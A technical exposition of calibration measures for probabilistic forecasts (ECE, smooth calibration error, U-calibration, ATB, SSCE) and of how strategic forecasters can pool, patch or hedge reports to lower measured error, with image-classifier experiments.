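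Calibeating another forecaster under one score doesn't guarantee calibeating them under another. In a ten-day example, one forecaster calibeats another under the Brier score but not under a different bounded score. Neither forecaster has any calibration error, so the results differ only because each score has its own measure of how well they sort the days.

The solution, which resembles cross-calibration, is to require the new forecaster to be calibrated within every combination of its own forecast and the original one. Foster and Hart prove that such a forecaster calibeats the original under every bounded proper score. A user who has the new forecasts gains nothing in the long run by also consulting the original ones, whatever the decision.

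With several original forecasters, the new one must be calibrated within every combination of their reports. For the two marquee renters with separate coins, this lowers the Brier loss from 0.22 to about 0.20, because the new forecaster says 68% when both renters say 60%, and says 20% otherwise. If the renters share a coin, comparing their reports adds no information, and the loss stays at 0.22.

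## How common calibration measures reward misreporting

Calibeating removes a forecaster's calibration error after the fact. Many principals instead measure the error and judge the forecaster by it. Suppose the forecaster has no rival and no stake in the user's decision, and only wants a low measured error. Truthful forecasts are calibrated, but the principal computes the error from a finite record, in which even truthful forecasts miss by chance. The forecaster can often lower its measured error by reporting something other than what it believes.

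### Three requirements for a measure

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a principal should want from a calibration measure. The forecaster knows the process that generates the weather and sees each outcome before making the next forecast. A truthful forecast is the chance of rain given the outcomes so far. The measure turns T forecasts and outcomes into a total error between 0 and T, so dividing by T gives the average error per forecast.

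- A measure is complete if accurate forecasts get a low error. A forecaster who correctly predicts every outcome with certainty must get exactly zero. If every day has the same chance of rain, a forecaster who always reports that chance must get a total error that grows more slowly than T, so that the average error vanishes.
- A measure is sound if bad forecasts get a high error. The total must grow in proportion to T for a forecaster who is certain and wrong every day, and for one who always reports the same wrong chance.
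- A measure is (a, b)-truthful if, for every process that could generate the weather,

$$\text{Err}(\text{truth}) \le a\cdot \text{OPT} + b$$

Here Err(truth) is the truthful forecaster's expected error, and OPT is the lowest expected error any forecaster could achieve. The measure is exactly truthful if a is 1 and b is 0, and approximately truthful if a and b are small. A measure that gives everyone an error of zero is exactly truthful and complete, but it is useless because it isn't sound.

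The first two requirements cover only forecasters who are certain every day or who never change their number. Hartline and colleagues give an example of a measure that adds the squared difference between the average report and the overall frequency of rain to the share of days when the forecaster was certain and wrong. This measure is complete and sound in the 2024 sense, but a forecaster who said 20% whenever the chance of rain was 80%, and 80% whenever it was 20%, would get an error close to zero.

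Hartline and colleagues therefore require the error to vanish for every kind of calibrated forecast as independent cases accumulate, but not for any miscalibrated one. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same conditions and also distinguishes additive truthfulness, where a is 1, from multiplicative truthfulness, where b is 0. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) keeps the 2024 conditions but extends completeness to require that the average error also vanish whenever the reports match the observed frequencies exactly.

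### Alternatives to ECE

ECE is sensitive to tiny changes in the reports. Qiao and Zheng (2024), in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction*, consider a record in which the event happens exactly half the time and the forecaster always says 50%, so the ECE is zero. If the forecaster adds a different tiny amount to each report, no two reports are the same, so each is compared with a single outcome and the ECE jumps to about 0.5.

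The smooth calibration error avoids this problem. If x_t is 1 when it rains on day t and 0 when it doesn't, and p_t is the report, the average error is

$$\frac{1}{T}\,\max_{f}\,\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(p_t)\,(x_t-p_t)$$

The function f gives each report a weight between −1 and 1, and the weights of two reports can't differ by more than the reports themselves do. Reports of 50% and 50.1% therefore get almost the same weight, and their errors cancel almost as if the two reports were equal. Without the restriction on how fast the weights can change, the formula would give the ECE.

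The distance from calibration is the smallest average change to the reports that would make them perfectly calibrated in hindsight. For example, the extreme forecaster, who says 100% or 0%, is wrong on about a fifth of days. It rains on about half of those days, so changing only the wrong reports to 50% would make the record calibrated. That moves about a fifth of the reports by 0.5 each, so the distance is about 0.1. The extreme forecaster's smooth calibration error is also about 0.1, compared with an ECE of 0.2.

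*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) introduced U-calibration for forecasters who don't know who will use their forecasts. It compares the forecaster's loss with the loss from always reporting the base rate, which is the frequency of rain in the whole record. The U-calibration error is the largest excess loss under any proper score with values between −1 and 1. If the error is low, no user would have done much better by following the base rate. The extreme forecaster has a high error, because the cautious user who needs 90% loses by believing it and would lose nothing by following the base rate.

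Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the U-calibration error is at most a constant times the ECE. Calibrated forecasts therefore have a low U-calibration error, but some miscalibrated forecasts do too.

### Pooling different cases

Suppose the true chances of many independent events are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and the forecaster knows each one. If truthful, it never gives the same number twice. Each report is then compared with a single outcome, 0 or 1, so the report misses by at least 1/3. The average miss is about 0.48, however many events there are.

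A forecaster who always says 50% has an expected ECE of about 0.04 over 100 events and 0.004 over 10,000. Even one who always says 51%, the wrong overall frequency, scores far better than the truthful forecaster. Hartline and colleagues, who credit the example to Qiao and Valiant, conclude that ECE is not complete in their stronger sense, because a calibrated forecaster's error doesn't approach zero as the number of events grows. Practitioners usually reduce the problem by grouping nearby reports into bins before comparing them with the outcomes.

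Binning doesn't remove the incentive to pool, however. Hartline and colleagues' result that averaging all the reports never raises the error applies to the binned ECE, the smooth calibration error and a slightly relaxed version of the distance from calibration, as well as to the ECE. For the ECE, the proof takes one line. If r_p is the frequency of rain when the forecaster says p, and n_p is the number of times it says p, then

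$$\sum_p \frac{n_p}{T}\,\lvert p-r_p\rvert \;\ge\; \Bigl\lvert \sum_p \frac{n_p}{T}\,(p-r_p)\Bigr\rvert$$

The right side is the gap between the average report and the overall frequency of rain, which is the ECE after pooling. Pooling lets overestimates cancel underestimates, which they can't do when the reports are kept separate.

Hartline and colleagues illustrate this with two events whose chances are 25% and 75%. The table repeats their calculation for one 20% day and one 80% day, with both forecasts made in advance.

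| Weather | Probability | Truthful: ECE | Truthful: smooth error | 50% on both days: either measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain only on the 80% day | 64% | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Rain on both days or neither | 32% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rain only on the 20% day | 4% | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Expected error | | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

The advantage shrinks over a longer record. Over 100 days, 50 of each kind, always forecasting 50% lowers the expected ECE only from about 0.045 to about 0.032, and both figures approach zero as the record grows. Pooling has a large, lasting advantage under ECE only when the truthful reports take so many different values that few repeat. Under the smooth calibration error, pooling can reduce the expected error by at most a constant factor if all the forecasts are made before any of the outcomes.

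Pooling is a pure case of withholding, because the 50% forecast is correct for the pooled days as a group. The user with the marquee would lose their whole gain so that the forecaster could lower its error by about 0.01.

### Patching up past errors

When the forecaster sees each outcome before the next forecast, it can also use later reports to offset earlier bad luck. Haghtalab and colleagues show this with weather that comes in blocks of three days. The first day is a coin flip, the second is sure to be dry, and the third is sure to be wet. A truthful forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. A strategic forecaster goes through each block as follows:

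1. On the first day, it says 50%, which is the truth.
2. If the first day was wet, it says 50% again on the second day, although it knows that day will be dry. It then says 100% on the third day.
3. If the first day was dry, it says 0% on the second day. It then says 50% on the third day, although it knows that day will be wet.

Either way, the block contains two reports of 50%, one followed by rain and one by a dry day. The reports of 0% and 100% are always right. The strategic forecaster's ECE, smooth calibration error and distance from calibration are therefore always exactly zero.

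The truthful forecaster's sure forecasts are also perfect, but its error on the coin flips depends on luck. Over 300 days, there are 100 flips, and the number that come up wet differs from half by about 4 on average. Over 30,000 days, the average difference is about 40. The truthful forecaster's total error thus grows in proportion to the square root of T.

This error is only about 0.013 per day over 300 days, but removing it by misreporting halves the user's average gain. With truthful forecasts, the user puts up the marquee on every sure wet day and gains 2 per block. The strategic forecaster says 50% on half of those days, so the user leaves the marquee in storage then and gains only 1 per block on average.

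ECE can penalize the truthful forecaster much more heavily. Suppose the first day of each block has a slightly different chance of rain, always between 25% and 75%. Each truthful report for those days is then unique and misses the outcome by at least 25 percentage points, so the total error grows in proportion to T. A strategic forecaster can report 50% on all those days, patch as before, and still have zero error.

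U-calibration allows a slightly different kind of patching. Suppose 100 coin-flip days are followed by 100 days that are sure to be wet. If more than half of the coin flips turn out wet, a user with a threshold of 50% would have gained by acting every day, as the base rate of about 75% would have led them to do. U-calibration counts this missed gain as error for the truthful forecaster. A strategic forecaster instead reports 62.5% on the coin-flip days and continues into the sure days until about 62.5% of the days with that report have been wet. This typically takes about 33 sure days, and the forecaster then reports 100% for the rest. Its expected total U-calibration error stays below a fixed limit however long the two halves are, while the truthful forecaster's grows with the square root of T.

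In all these examples, the strategic forecaster groups sure days with uncertain ones, and its reports match the outcome frequencies in those groups. This kind of patching is therefore withholding, even though some of the reports are far from the truth on the day.

Patching also works when no day is sure. Qiao and Zheng consider a forecaster facing independent coin flips. The forecaster starts by saying 50%. If it has rained more often than forecast so far, the forecaster says slightly more than 50%, so that later misses tend to go the other way. Smooth calibration error and distance from calibration treat the two numbers as almost the same, so the misses cancel. Qiao and Zheng prove that the forecaster can keep its total expected distance from calibration over T flips to the order of (log T)^1.5. As the number of flips rises from 10,000 to 1,000,000, this bound less than doubles, while the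 truthful forecaster's error grows about tenfold.

This second kind of patching is false reporting. Every day has the same 50% chance of rain, so the forecaster has no information to withhold, and any other forecast is wrong. It is also harder to dismiss as a special case, because Haghtalab and colleagues prove that a similar strategy works for smooth calibration error whenever the outcomes are independent and their chances all stay a fixed distance away from 0% and 100%, as in the rain example. A forecaster who made all its forecasts in advance couldn't patch, because it wouldn't yet know how earlier outcomes had differed from its forecasts.

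### Hedging against regret

U-calibration also creates an incentive to overstate uncertainty, a practice Qiao and Zhao call hedging. Their example uses the same two chances of rain as the rain example, with 20% on half of the days and 80% on the other half. The truthful forecaster reports these numbers, while the hedging forecaster reports 40% and 60% instead.

The truthful forecaster can fail a user with a threshold just above 20%, who doesn't act on reports of 20%. If it happens to rain on 24% of those days, the user would have done better to act on them, as the base rate of 50% would have led them to do. The same problem arises for a user with a threshold just below 80%. Over a record with 50 days of each report, chance alone gives the truthful forecaster some U-calibration error about two thirds of the time.

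The hedging forecaster avoids both problems. The user with a threshold just above 20% acts every day, even when the report is 40%. Following the base rate would lead to the same actions, so this user has no regret. A user with a threshold between 40% and 60% acts only on the 60% days, when it rains 80% of the time. This user would do better by following the base rate only after an extreme run of luck. Over the same 100 days, the hedging forecaster has a nonzero U-calibration error only about 1% of the time. Its expected error falls exponentially as T grows, whereas the truthful forecaster's total error grows with the square root of T.

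The users are still worse off. A user who should act only when the probability is above 30% now acts on the 20% days and loses by it. A user who should act only when it is above 70% never acts and misses the gain on the 80% days. U-calibration doesn't count either loss because it compares the forecasts only with the base rate, which would have led each user to make the same decisions as the forecasts did.

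The hedging forecaster reports falsely but withholds no information. It says 60% on every 80% day and on no others, though it uses the same two numbers as the coarse forecaster. Its reports therefore don't match the actual frequencies, and its ECE is 0.2. A user could still recover everything it knows by relabeling its reports, as with the extreme forecaster's.

Qiao and Zhao describe another weakness of U-calibration, which arises because a tiny change in a forecast can change a user's action. Suppose the chance of rain starts at 50%, then rises slightly after each wet day and falls slightly after each dry day, with each step half the size of the one before. The chance is then below its final value on every wet day and above it on every dry day. A user whose threshold is that final value would follow the truthful forecasts and choose the wrong action every day. The truthful forecaster's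 total error grows in proportion to the number of days, T, while a forecaster who says 50% every day gets an error on the order of the square root of T.

That example depends on a process with unlimited precision, and the false reports are almost harmless. Hedging is the more practical concern. Qiao and Zhao show that a forecaster still gains by hedging when random noise alters the true chances, and when the principal computes the error on a random subset of the days.

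### The 2024 comparison

Haghtalab and colleagues compared existing measures by their own definitions. For each measure, the table gives total errors over T forecasts on whichever of the processes they constructed is least favorable to the truthful forecaster.

| Measure | Complete? | Sound? | Best strategy's error | Truthful forecaster's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, maximum swap regret | Yes | Yes | 0 | Order of T |
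| Smooth calibration error, distance from calibration, interval calibration error, Laplace-kernel calibration error | Yes | Yes | 0 | Order of √T |
| U-calibration error | Yes | Yes | Below a fixed limit | Order of √T |
| Brier score and other proper scores | No | Yes | Same as the truthful forecaster's | Lowest possible |
| Smooth calibration error plus √T | No | Yes | Within a constant factor of the truthful forecaster's | Order of √T |

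Maximum swap regret is the largest swap regret that any user could incur by following the forecasts. Interval calibration error sorts the reports into bins and adds a penalty for wide bins. Laplace-kernel calibration error resembles smooth calibration error but allows a different set of weights. The comparison also included a new measure, which applies smooth calibration error to random subsets of the days. It was the only measure to meet all three requirements, though it met the truthfulness requirement only approximately.

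The Brier score is exactly truthful because it adds up a proper score for each forecast. No later report can change the loss from an earlier one, so the forecaster gains nothing by pooling, patching or hedging. But the score isn't complete. If every day is a fair coin flip, a forecaster who truthfully says 50% every time loses 0.25 a day, or T/4 over T days. This loss grows linearly in T, as does the loss of a forecaster who is wrong about everything.

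Any proper score that isn't zero everywhere has this defect, because its refinement part charges even a truthful forecaster for unpredictable weather.

The last row of the table shows an easy way to get approximate truthfulness without a proper score. The truthful forecaster's smooth calibration error is at most a constant times √T in expectation, so adding √T to everyone's error puts the truthful forecaster within a constant factor of the best strategy. But a forecaster who predicted every outcome correctly with certainty would then get an error of √T instead of zero, so the new measure isn't complete. The change also leaves the forecaster's incentives exactly as they were, because the same report still gives the lowest error.

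## Exactly truthful measures when all forecasts come first

A forecaster that must make every forecast before seeing any outcome can't compensate for past errors. This batch setting is common in practice. For example, a hospital can check a tumour-detecting program by running it on old scans and then comparing all its reports with the diagnoses. Pooling still lowers the measured error under ECE and the smooth calibration error. But Hartline and colleagues found a complete and sound measure, the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB), under which no misreport, including pooling, lowers the expected error.

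### Two bins and a random boundary

The principal computes the ATB of T forecasts as follows:

1. Pick a boundary s between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.
2. Put the reports below s in one bin and the rest in the other.
3. In each bin, add up the differences between the reports and the outcomes, counting rain as 1 and a dry day as 0. Square each bin's total.
4. Add the two squares and divide by T².
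5. Average the result over all possible boundaries.

If p_t is the report for day t and x_t the outcome, the formula is

$$\text{ATB} = \frac{1}{T^2}\,E_s\!\left[\Bigl(\sum_{t:\,p_t<s}(p_t-x_t)\Bigr)^2+\Bigl(\sum_{t:\,p_t\ge s}(p_t-x_t)\Bigr)^2\right]$$

Suppose again that there is one 20% day and one 80% day, with both forecasts made in advance. If it rains only on the 80% day, the truthful forecaster's errors are +0.2 and −0.2. With probability 60%, the bin boundary falls between the two reports and separates the errors, so their squares add up to 0.08. Otherwise the reports share a bin and the errors cancel. The average is 0.048, and dividing by 2² gives 0.012.

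| Weather | Probability | Truthful: ATB | 50% on both days: ATB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain only on the 80% day | 64% | 0.012 | 0 |
| Rain on both days or neither | 32% | 0.202 | 0.250 |
| Rain only on the 20% day | 4% | 0.192 | 0 |
| Expected error | | 0.080 | 0.080 |

Saying 50% on both days halved the expected error under ECE, but it doesn't change the expected error under ATB. The truthful forecaster still does worse when it rains on exactly one day, but it does better when it rains on both days or neither, and the two effects cancel.

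### Why no false report does better

Let q_t be the truthful forecast for day t, and suppose that the outcomes are independent. Once the forecaster has made its reports, any given boundary determines which days fall in which bin. The total error in a bin B then has two parts:

$$\sum_{t\in B}(p_t-x_t)=\sum_{t\in B}(p_t-q_t)+\sum_{t\in B}(q_t-x_t)$$

The first part is the forecaster's own doing. The second is luck, which averages zero. The variance of a sum of independent outcomes is the sum of their variances, so the expected square of the total is

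$$\Bigl(\sum_{t\in B}(p_t-q_t)\Bigr)^2+\sum_{t\in B}q_t(1-q_t)$$

Every day belongs to exactly one bin. When we add up the bins, the variance terms therefore come to the same total however the forecaster has sorted the days:

$$E[\text{ATB}]=\text{bias}+\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}q_t(1-q_t)$$

The bias term is the ATB computed with the truthful forecasts in place of the outcomes. It is never negative, and it is zero for a truthful forecaster. The reports can't change the variance term, so no reports can have a lower expected ATB than truthful ones. The expected Brier loss splits in the same way.

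Ordinary binned ECE fails because of how it weights the bins. In its squared version, the principal takes the average error in each bin, squares it and weights it by the bin's share of the days. If |B| is the number of days in bin B, this gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{B}\frac{1}{|B|}\Bigl(\sum_{t\in B}(p_t-x_t)\Bigr)^2$$

Dividing by |B| turns each bin's total variance into an average variance, so a truthful forecaster's expected error grows with the number of bins it uses. Suppose the event has an 80% chance on half of the T days and a 20% chance on the other half. The truthful forecaster uses two bins and has an expected error of 0.32/T, while a forecaster who says 50% every day uses one bin and has an expected error of 0.16/T.

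ATB avoids this by leaving out the division by bin size. Making all the bins the same size also works, because the division then affects them equally. The principal sorts the reports, breaks ties at random and cuts the list into k equal groups. Hartline and colleagues show that the squared error is then truthful, and also complete and sound if k grows at a suitable rate with the number of forecasts, for example as its cube root.

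Squaring is also essential. If the principal computes ATB with absolute values instead of squares, and divides by T instead of T², the truthful forecaster's expected error in the two-day example is 0.256, compared with 0.16 for forecasting 50% on both days. Truthfulness fails because average absolute errors, unlike variances, don't add up across independent outcomes.

### What happens when outcomes are linked

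The proof needs the outcomes to be independent given what the forecaster knows. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that dry and wet days will strictly alternate, starting with a dry one, and a 50% chance that every day is a fair coin flip. Its truthful forecasts for the chance of a wet day are 25%, 75%, 25% and so on.

These forecasts are miscalibrated whichever theory is right. On the days with a forecast of 25%, it will either never rain or rain about half the time. The truthful forecaster's expected ATB therefore stays above 1/64, or about 0.016, however long the record is. A forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated under both theories and has an expected ATB of only 0.125/T over an even number of days.

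This example adapts one that Hartline and colleagues use to explain why an exactly truthful calibration measure had seemed impossible. If dry and wet days alternate, always saying 50% and predicting every day correctly are both calibrated, but forecasts halfway between the two are badly miscalibrated. Yet a truthful measure normally has to improve as reports move towards the outcomes. This conflict disappears only because a forecaster who considers the outcomes independent can't hold the mixed belief above.

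A principal should therefore be careful about using ATB when the outcomes share a cause, such as the results of one election in many districts. Gokul and colleagues prove that even with independent outcomes, no complete and sound measure is exactly truthful if the forecaster sees outcomes along the way.

### Why two bins are enough

The proof of truthfulness holds for any way of choosing the bins that depends only on the reports and perhaps on chance. All of these measures are complete for the same reason as ATB, but they aren't all sound. With a single bin, the measure is the squared difference between the average report and the overall frequency of rain, so a forecaster who swaps 20% and 80% gets an error close to zero.

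This forecaster's ATB is about 0.11 over a long record, so two bins with a moving boundary are enough to detect the miscalibration. It is less obvious that two bins are enough in general, because errors of opposite sign can cancel within a large bin. The interval calibration error adjusts the number of bins to the data for this reason.

Hartline and colleagues prove soundness by comparing ATB with the smooth calibration error, which gives similar reports similar weights. Any gradually rising set of weights is an average of simple steps, each giving −1 to reports below some boundary and +1 to the rest. If the errors on either side of a boundary are small for nearly all boundaries, no average of such steps can reveal a large error. The limit on how fast the weights can change ensures that no narrow range of boundaries counts for too much. A similar argument covers weights that rise and fall.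 If smCE is the smooth calibration error, the result is

$$\tfrac{2}{9}\,\text{smCE}^2\;\le\;\text{ATB}\;\le\;6\,\text{smCE}$$

ATB therefore approaches zero only when the smooth calibration error does. For the extreme forecaster, whose smooth calibration error is about 0.1, ATB is about 0.02.

Completeness follows from the formula for the expected error. The bias term is zero for the truthful forecaster, and the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is at most ¼, so the expected ATB is at most 1/(4T). The same bound holds for any calibrated forecaster when the cases are independent draws from the same source.

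ATB also changes smoothly. Moving every report by one percentage point changes ATB by at most 0.06, whereas much smaller moves can make ECE jump.

The measure is also fast to compute. The principal sorts the reports and keeps a running total of the errors from each end of the list, then adds up the squared totals, weighting each by the gap between neighbouring reports. Sorting is the slowest step and takes time proportional to T log T. Rounding the reports first can give an answer within ε of the exact one in time proportional to T + 1/ε. The fastest known methods for the smooth calibration error and the distance from calibration take time proportional to T log² T and T² log T, respectively.

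A principal can also turn ATB into a pass-or-fail test. With T independent cases, a calibrated forecaster's ATB is at most 1/T with probability at least 3/4. If the forecaster's distance from calibration exceeds a certain constant times 1/√T, the ATB is above 2/T with probability at least 3/4. No test can reliably detect much smaller miscalibration from the same number of cases.

### What withholding costs under ATB

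Truthfulness guarantees that honest reports are among the best, but not that withholding costs much. Suppose each of T days is independently an 80% day or a 20% day, with equal chances. The truthful forecaster has no bias, and every day has a variance of 0.16, so

$$E[\text{ATB}_{\text{truth}}]=\frac{1}{T^2}\cdot 0.16\,T=\frac{0.16}{T}$$

The flat forecaster says 50% every day, so all its reports share a bin whatever the boundary. Without knowing what kind of day it is, each day is a coin flip with a variance of 0.25. This gives

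$$E[\text{ATB}_{\text{flat}}]=\frac{1}{T^2}\cdot 0.25\,T=\frac{0.25}{T}$$

Dividing the two forecasters' expected Brier losses by T gives these values. Hartline and colleagues prove that ATB equals expected Brier loss divided by T for every calibrated forecaster when the cases are independent draws, and that a miscalibrated forecaster's ATB exceeds its own Brier loss divided by T. The table adds the other forecasters, including the marquee renter who pools dry days with wet ones.

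| Forecaster | Expected ATB | Over 100 days | Over 10,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0.16/T | 0.0016 | 0.000016 |
| Marquee renter | 0.22/T | 0.0022 | 0.000022 |
| Coarse | 0.24/T | 0.0024 | 0.000024 |
| Flat | 0.25/T | 0.0025 | 0.000025 |
| Extreme | 0.02 + 0.18/T | 0.0218 | 0.020018 |

The calibrated forecasters are in the right order, but the differences between them soon become tiny. Over 100 days, the marquee renter gets about 25 extra rentals and adds only 0.0006 to its ATB. The extreme forecaster's reports give the user all the information, but its error is about nine times the flat forecaster's over 100 days and about 800 times over 10,000 days.

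Even these small differences depend on the forecaster deciding how to report before it knows how many days of each kind there will be. A program that treats every scan separately must do this, and Hartline and colleagues prove that only truthful reporting minimizes expected ATB for such forecasters. A forecaster who sees all the cases before reporting any of them can withhold information without raising its expected ATB. If exactly half of the days are of each kind, saying 50% every day has no bias, because the overestimates on the 20% days cancel the underestimates on the 80% days. The expected ATB is then 0.16/T, the same as for truthful reports.

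Other mixes give the same result. If 53 of 100 days turn out to be 80% days, the average chance of rain is 51.8%, and reporting 51.8% every day ties with the truth. Any other pooling also ties if each report equals the average truthful forecast for the days that receive it. ATB removes the reward for withholding information, but a forecaster who knows the mix gains nothing by reporting each day's truthful forecast instead.

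### Why every complete measure has this weakness

The shrinking reward isn't a peculiarity of ATB. It follows from completeness itself. The truthful and flat forecasters are both calibrated, so under any complete measure Err, both expected errors vanish as independent cases accumulate:

$$E[\text{Err}_T(\text{flat})]-E[\text{Err}_T(\text{truth})]\;\longrightarrow\;0-0=0$$

The same holds for any other calibrated way of withholding. A complete measure can give a truthful forecaster a small advantage on a short record, but not a lasting one. The Brier score penalizes always saying 50% by 0.09 per forecast, however long the record, and it can do this only because it isn't complete.

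Soundness makes the comparison worse for a forecaster that is informative but slightly wrong. Its error must stay above some positive level, while a useless calibrated forecaster's error goes to zero. Suppose a forecaster says 81% on days when the true chance is 80%, and 21% on days when it is 20%. Being one point too high adds about 0.00007 to its expected ATB. From about day 1,300 on, this outweighs its advantage in information, so the flat forecaster has the lower expected ATB. The user with the marquee would still gain 0.5 a day from the slightly wrong forecaster and nothing from the flat one.

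The principal could multiply the ATB by T to stop the reward from shrinking. The expected error would then be 0.16 for the truthful forecaster and 0.25 for the flat one, however long the record, so the measure would no longer be complete. It would also remain very noisy, because multiplying both errors by T doesn't change which is lower. In the rain example, the flat forecaster gets a lower ATB than the truthful one on the same long record about 46% of the time. The truthful forecaster gets the better Brier score more than 99.9% of the time after only 100 days.

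A principal who wants all of a forecaster's information thus needs a proper score as well as a calibration measure. ATB can replace ECE for checking whether events happen as often as forecast, without giving the forecaster a reason to make the probabilities less informative.

### Forecasts with more than two outcomes

Many forecasters assign probabilities to more than two possible outcomes. A program that labels photographs, for example, may give probabilities for 100 kinds of object. *Making and Evaluating Calibrated Forecasts* (Lu, Hartline and colleagues, 2025) extends the truthful measures to this case.

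The principal can treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question. For the class "dog", it compares the reported probability of a dog with whether the photograph shows one. It computes a truthful measure for every class and averages the results. Truthful reports give the lowest expected error for each class and therefore for the average. Lu and colleagues call this class-wise aggregation and use squared errors in equal-sized bins for each class.

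Machine-learning researchers more often check only the top class, the one to which the program gives the highest probability. They compare the program's confidence in this class with how often the class is correct. This check isn't truthful even with squared errors, because the program's reports also determine which class the principal checks.

Suppose there are 100 classes, and in every photograph one class has a 50% chance of being correct, another has 49% and a third has 1%. With n photographs, a truthful program reports 50% for its top class and has an expected error of 0.25/n. If the program instead reports 1% for every class, a fixed tie-breaking rule picks the top class. If the rule picks the third class, the program is right 1% of the time, matching its report, and its expected error is 0.01 × 0.99/n, or about 0.01/n. Withholding its information therefore cuts the program's expected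 error by a factor of about 25, because an almost certain failure is easy to predict. A forecaster that steers a user towards an option almost sure to fail exploits the same weakness in a symmetric score.

In a 2026 revision, Lu and colleagues correct the problem by adding the share of wrong top guesses, divided by n, to the error. If the top class has a chance q of being right and the program reports q as its confidence, the expected error becomes

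$$\frac{q(1-q)+(1-q)}{n}=\frac{1-q^2}{n}$$

This falls as q rises, so the program does best by ranking the most likely class first and reporting its probability correctly. In the example, the truthful report now scores 0.75/n and the false report almost 1/n. The correction is at most 1/n, so it approaches zero as the number of photographs grows, and the measure remains complete and sound as a check on confidence in the top class. But the program has no incentive to report honest probabilities for the other 99 classes, as long as none of them is higher than the top one.

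### Keeping more informative forecasters ahead

If a calibrated forecaster A is at least as informative as B in Blackwell's sense, a truthful measure never gives A the higher expected error. Lu and colleagues prove this by noting that someone who hears only A's forecasts can imitate B's by adding noise, without seeing the outcomes. A's forecasts are that person's truthful report, and a truthful measure can't give any other report a lower expected error. The same reasoning shows that correcting a forecaster's stated probabilities, such as changing 100% to 80%, never raises its expected error.

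The result doesn't depend on how many bins the principal uses, whereas ordinary binned ECE can rank the same forecasters differently when the number of bins changes. Minderer and colleagues observed such reversals in image classifiers in 2021. More accurate classifiers looked better calibrated with many bins and worse calibrated with few.

The order can still hold when forecasters are slightly miscalibrated. The expected error times n is the loss the forecaster would have after relabelling plus a penalty for its miscalibration. A more informative forecaster still has the lower expected error as long as its penalty is smaller than its advantage in loss. But for a fixed degree of miscalibration, the penalty usually grows with n, as it did for the forecaster whose forecasts were one point too high.

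### Ranking image classifiers

Lu and colleagues tested how much the number of bins matters in practice. They took nine image classifiers of different sizes that had already been trained on a large collection of photographs, and trained them further on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They saved each classifier repeatedly during training. For each saved version, they used 5,000 photographs to adjust its overall level of confidence and another 5,000 to measure its errors.

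One comparison used 40 training runs of a single small classifier, each with a different amount of data. The other used 45 runs, five for each of the nine classifiers. The table shows how closely the ranking by each calibration measure matched the ranking by the share of wrong labels. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

| Measure | Runs compared | 2,000 bins | 20 bins | 5 bins |
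|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ECE, top class | One classifier | 0.97 | −0.01 | −0.28 |
| | Nine classifiers | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Squared error, top class, uncorrected | One classifier | 0.97 | 0.05 | −0.12 |
| | Nine classifiers | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Squared error, top class, corrected | One classifier | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| | Nine classifiers | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Squared error, class-wise | One classifier | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
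| | Nine classifiers | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The class-wise measure was by far the most stable. Its 20-bin and 5-bin rankings had a correlation of 0.997 in both comparisons. With only five bins, ordinary ECE reversed direction for the single classifier and gave better scores to less accurate versions.

The high figures for 2,000 bins are little evidence of how well calibrated the forecasts are. With 5,000 photographs, each bin holds only two or three, so the squared measures are close to the sum of each photograph's squared error. The columns for 20 and 5 bins are a better test.

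For the single classifier, the corrected top-class measure did much worse than the class-wise one in those columns, although both are truthful. With five bins, the top-class measure's correlation fell to 0.27. Across the nine classifiers, the two measures did about equally well with 20 bins, and the corrected top-class measure fell behind only with five. Truthfulness concerns the expected error, but each ranking uses one set of photographs and so depends partly on luck. Luck has a large effect on the top-class measure with five bins because it adds up only five squared totals, while the class-wise measure averages over 100 classes and so uses 500. This probably explains much of the difference in performance, though any miscalibration that remained after the adjustment could also have contributed.

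A close match with accuracy also isn't evidence that a measure detects miscalibration. The adjustment had left the classifiers close to calibrated, and for calibrated classifiers the expected class-wise error is the Brier loss divided by a constant. The measure can therefore rank such classifiers only by how much their forecasts reveal about the outcomes.

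## Nearly truthful measures when outcomes arrive one by one

ATB is exactly truthful only because the forecaster makes every report before it sees any outcome. A bin's total error is the sum of a part the forecaster causes and a part due to luck, so squaring it produces a cross term equal to twice the product of the two parts. In the batch setting, the forecaster can't know its luck when it chooses its reports, so the product averages zero. In the sequential setting, it can follow bad luck with deliberate errors in the opposite direction, which makes the product negative on average and lowers the expected squared error.

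In the earlier example of weather in three-day blocks (a coin flip, a sure dry day and a sure wet day), the forecaster who offsets its errors gets an ATB of exactly zero. The truthful forecaster's expected ATB is about 0.083/T over T days.

### Scoring a random half of the days

Haghtalab and colleagues found that a small change to the smooth calibration error removes most of the gain from patching. They call the new measure the subsampled smooth calibration error, or SSCE. The principal computes it as follows:

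1. Toss a coin for each day and drop the days that come up tails.
2. Compute the smooth calibration error on the remaining days, as a total rather than an average.
3. Average the result over all possible sets of tosses.

If S is the set of days that remain, the formula is

$$\text{SSCE}=E_S\left[\max_f \sum_{t\in S} f(p_t)\,(x_t-p_t)\right]$$

The other symbols mean the same as in the smooth calibration error. Even if the forecaster knows this formula, it can't make its errors cancel in every sample, because two errors cancel only if both days remain in the sample.

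Suppose all the reports that miss have the same value, so that the smooth error is the absolute value of their total error. The total error on the sampled days then has two parts. One is half the total error on the full record, which the forecaster can reduce to zero by patching. The other is random noise from the sampling, which the forecaster can't cancel because its variance is a quarter of the sum of the squared misses, (x_t − p_t)².

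In the three-day blocks, the truthful forecaster says 50% once per block and the patching forecaster says it twice. Patching removes the first part of the error but doubles the variance of the second. The total variance is one eighth per block for both forecasters, and their expected SSCE is the same.

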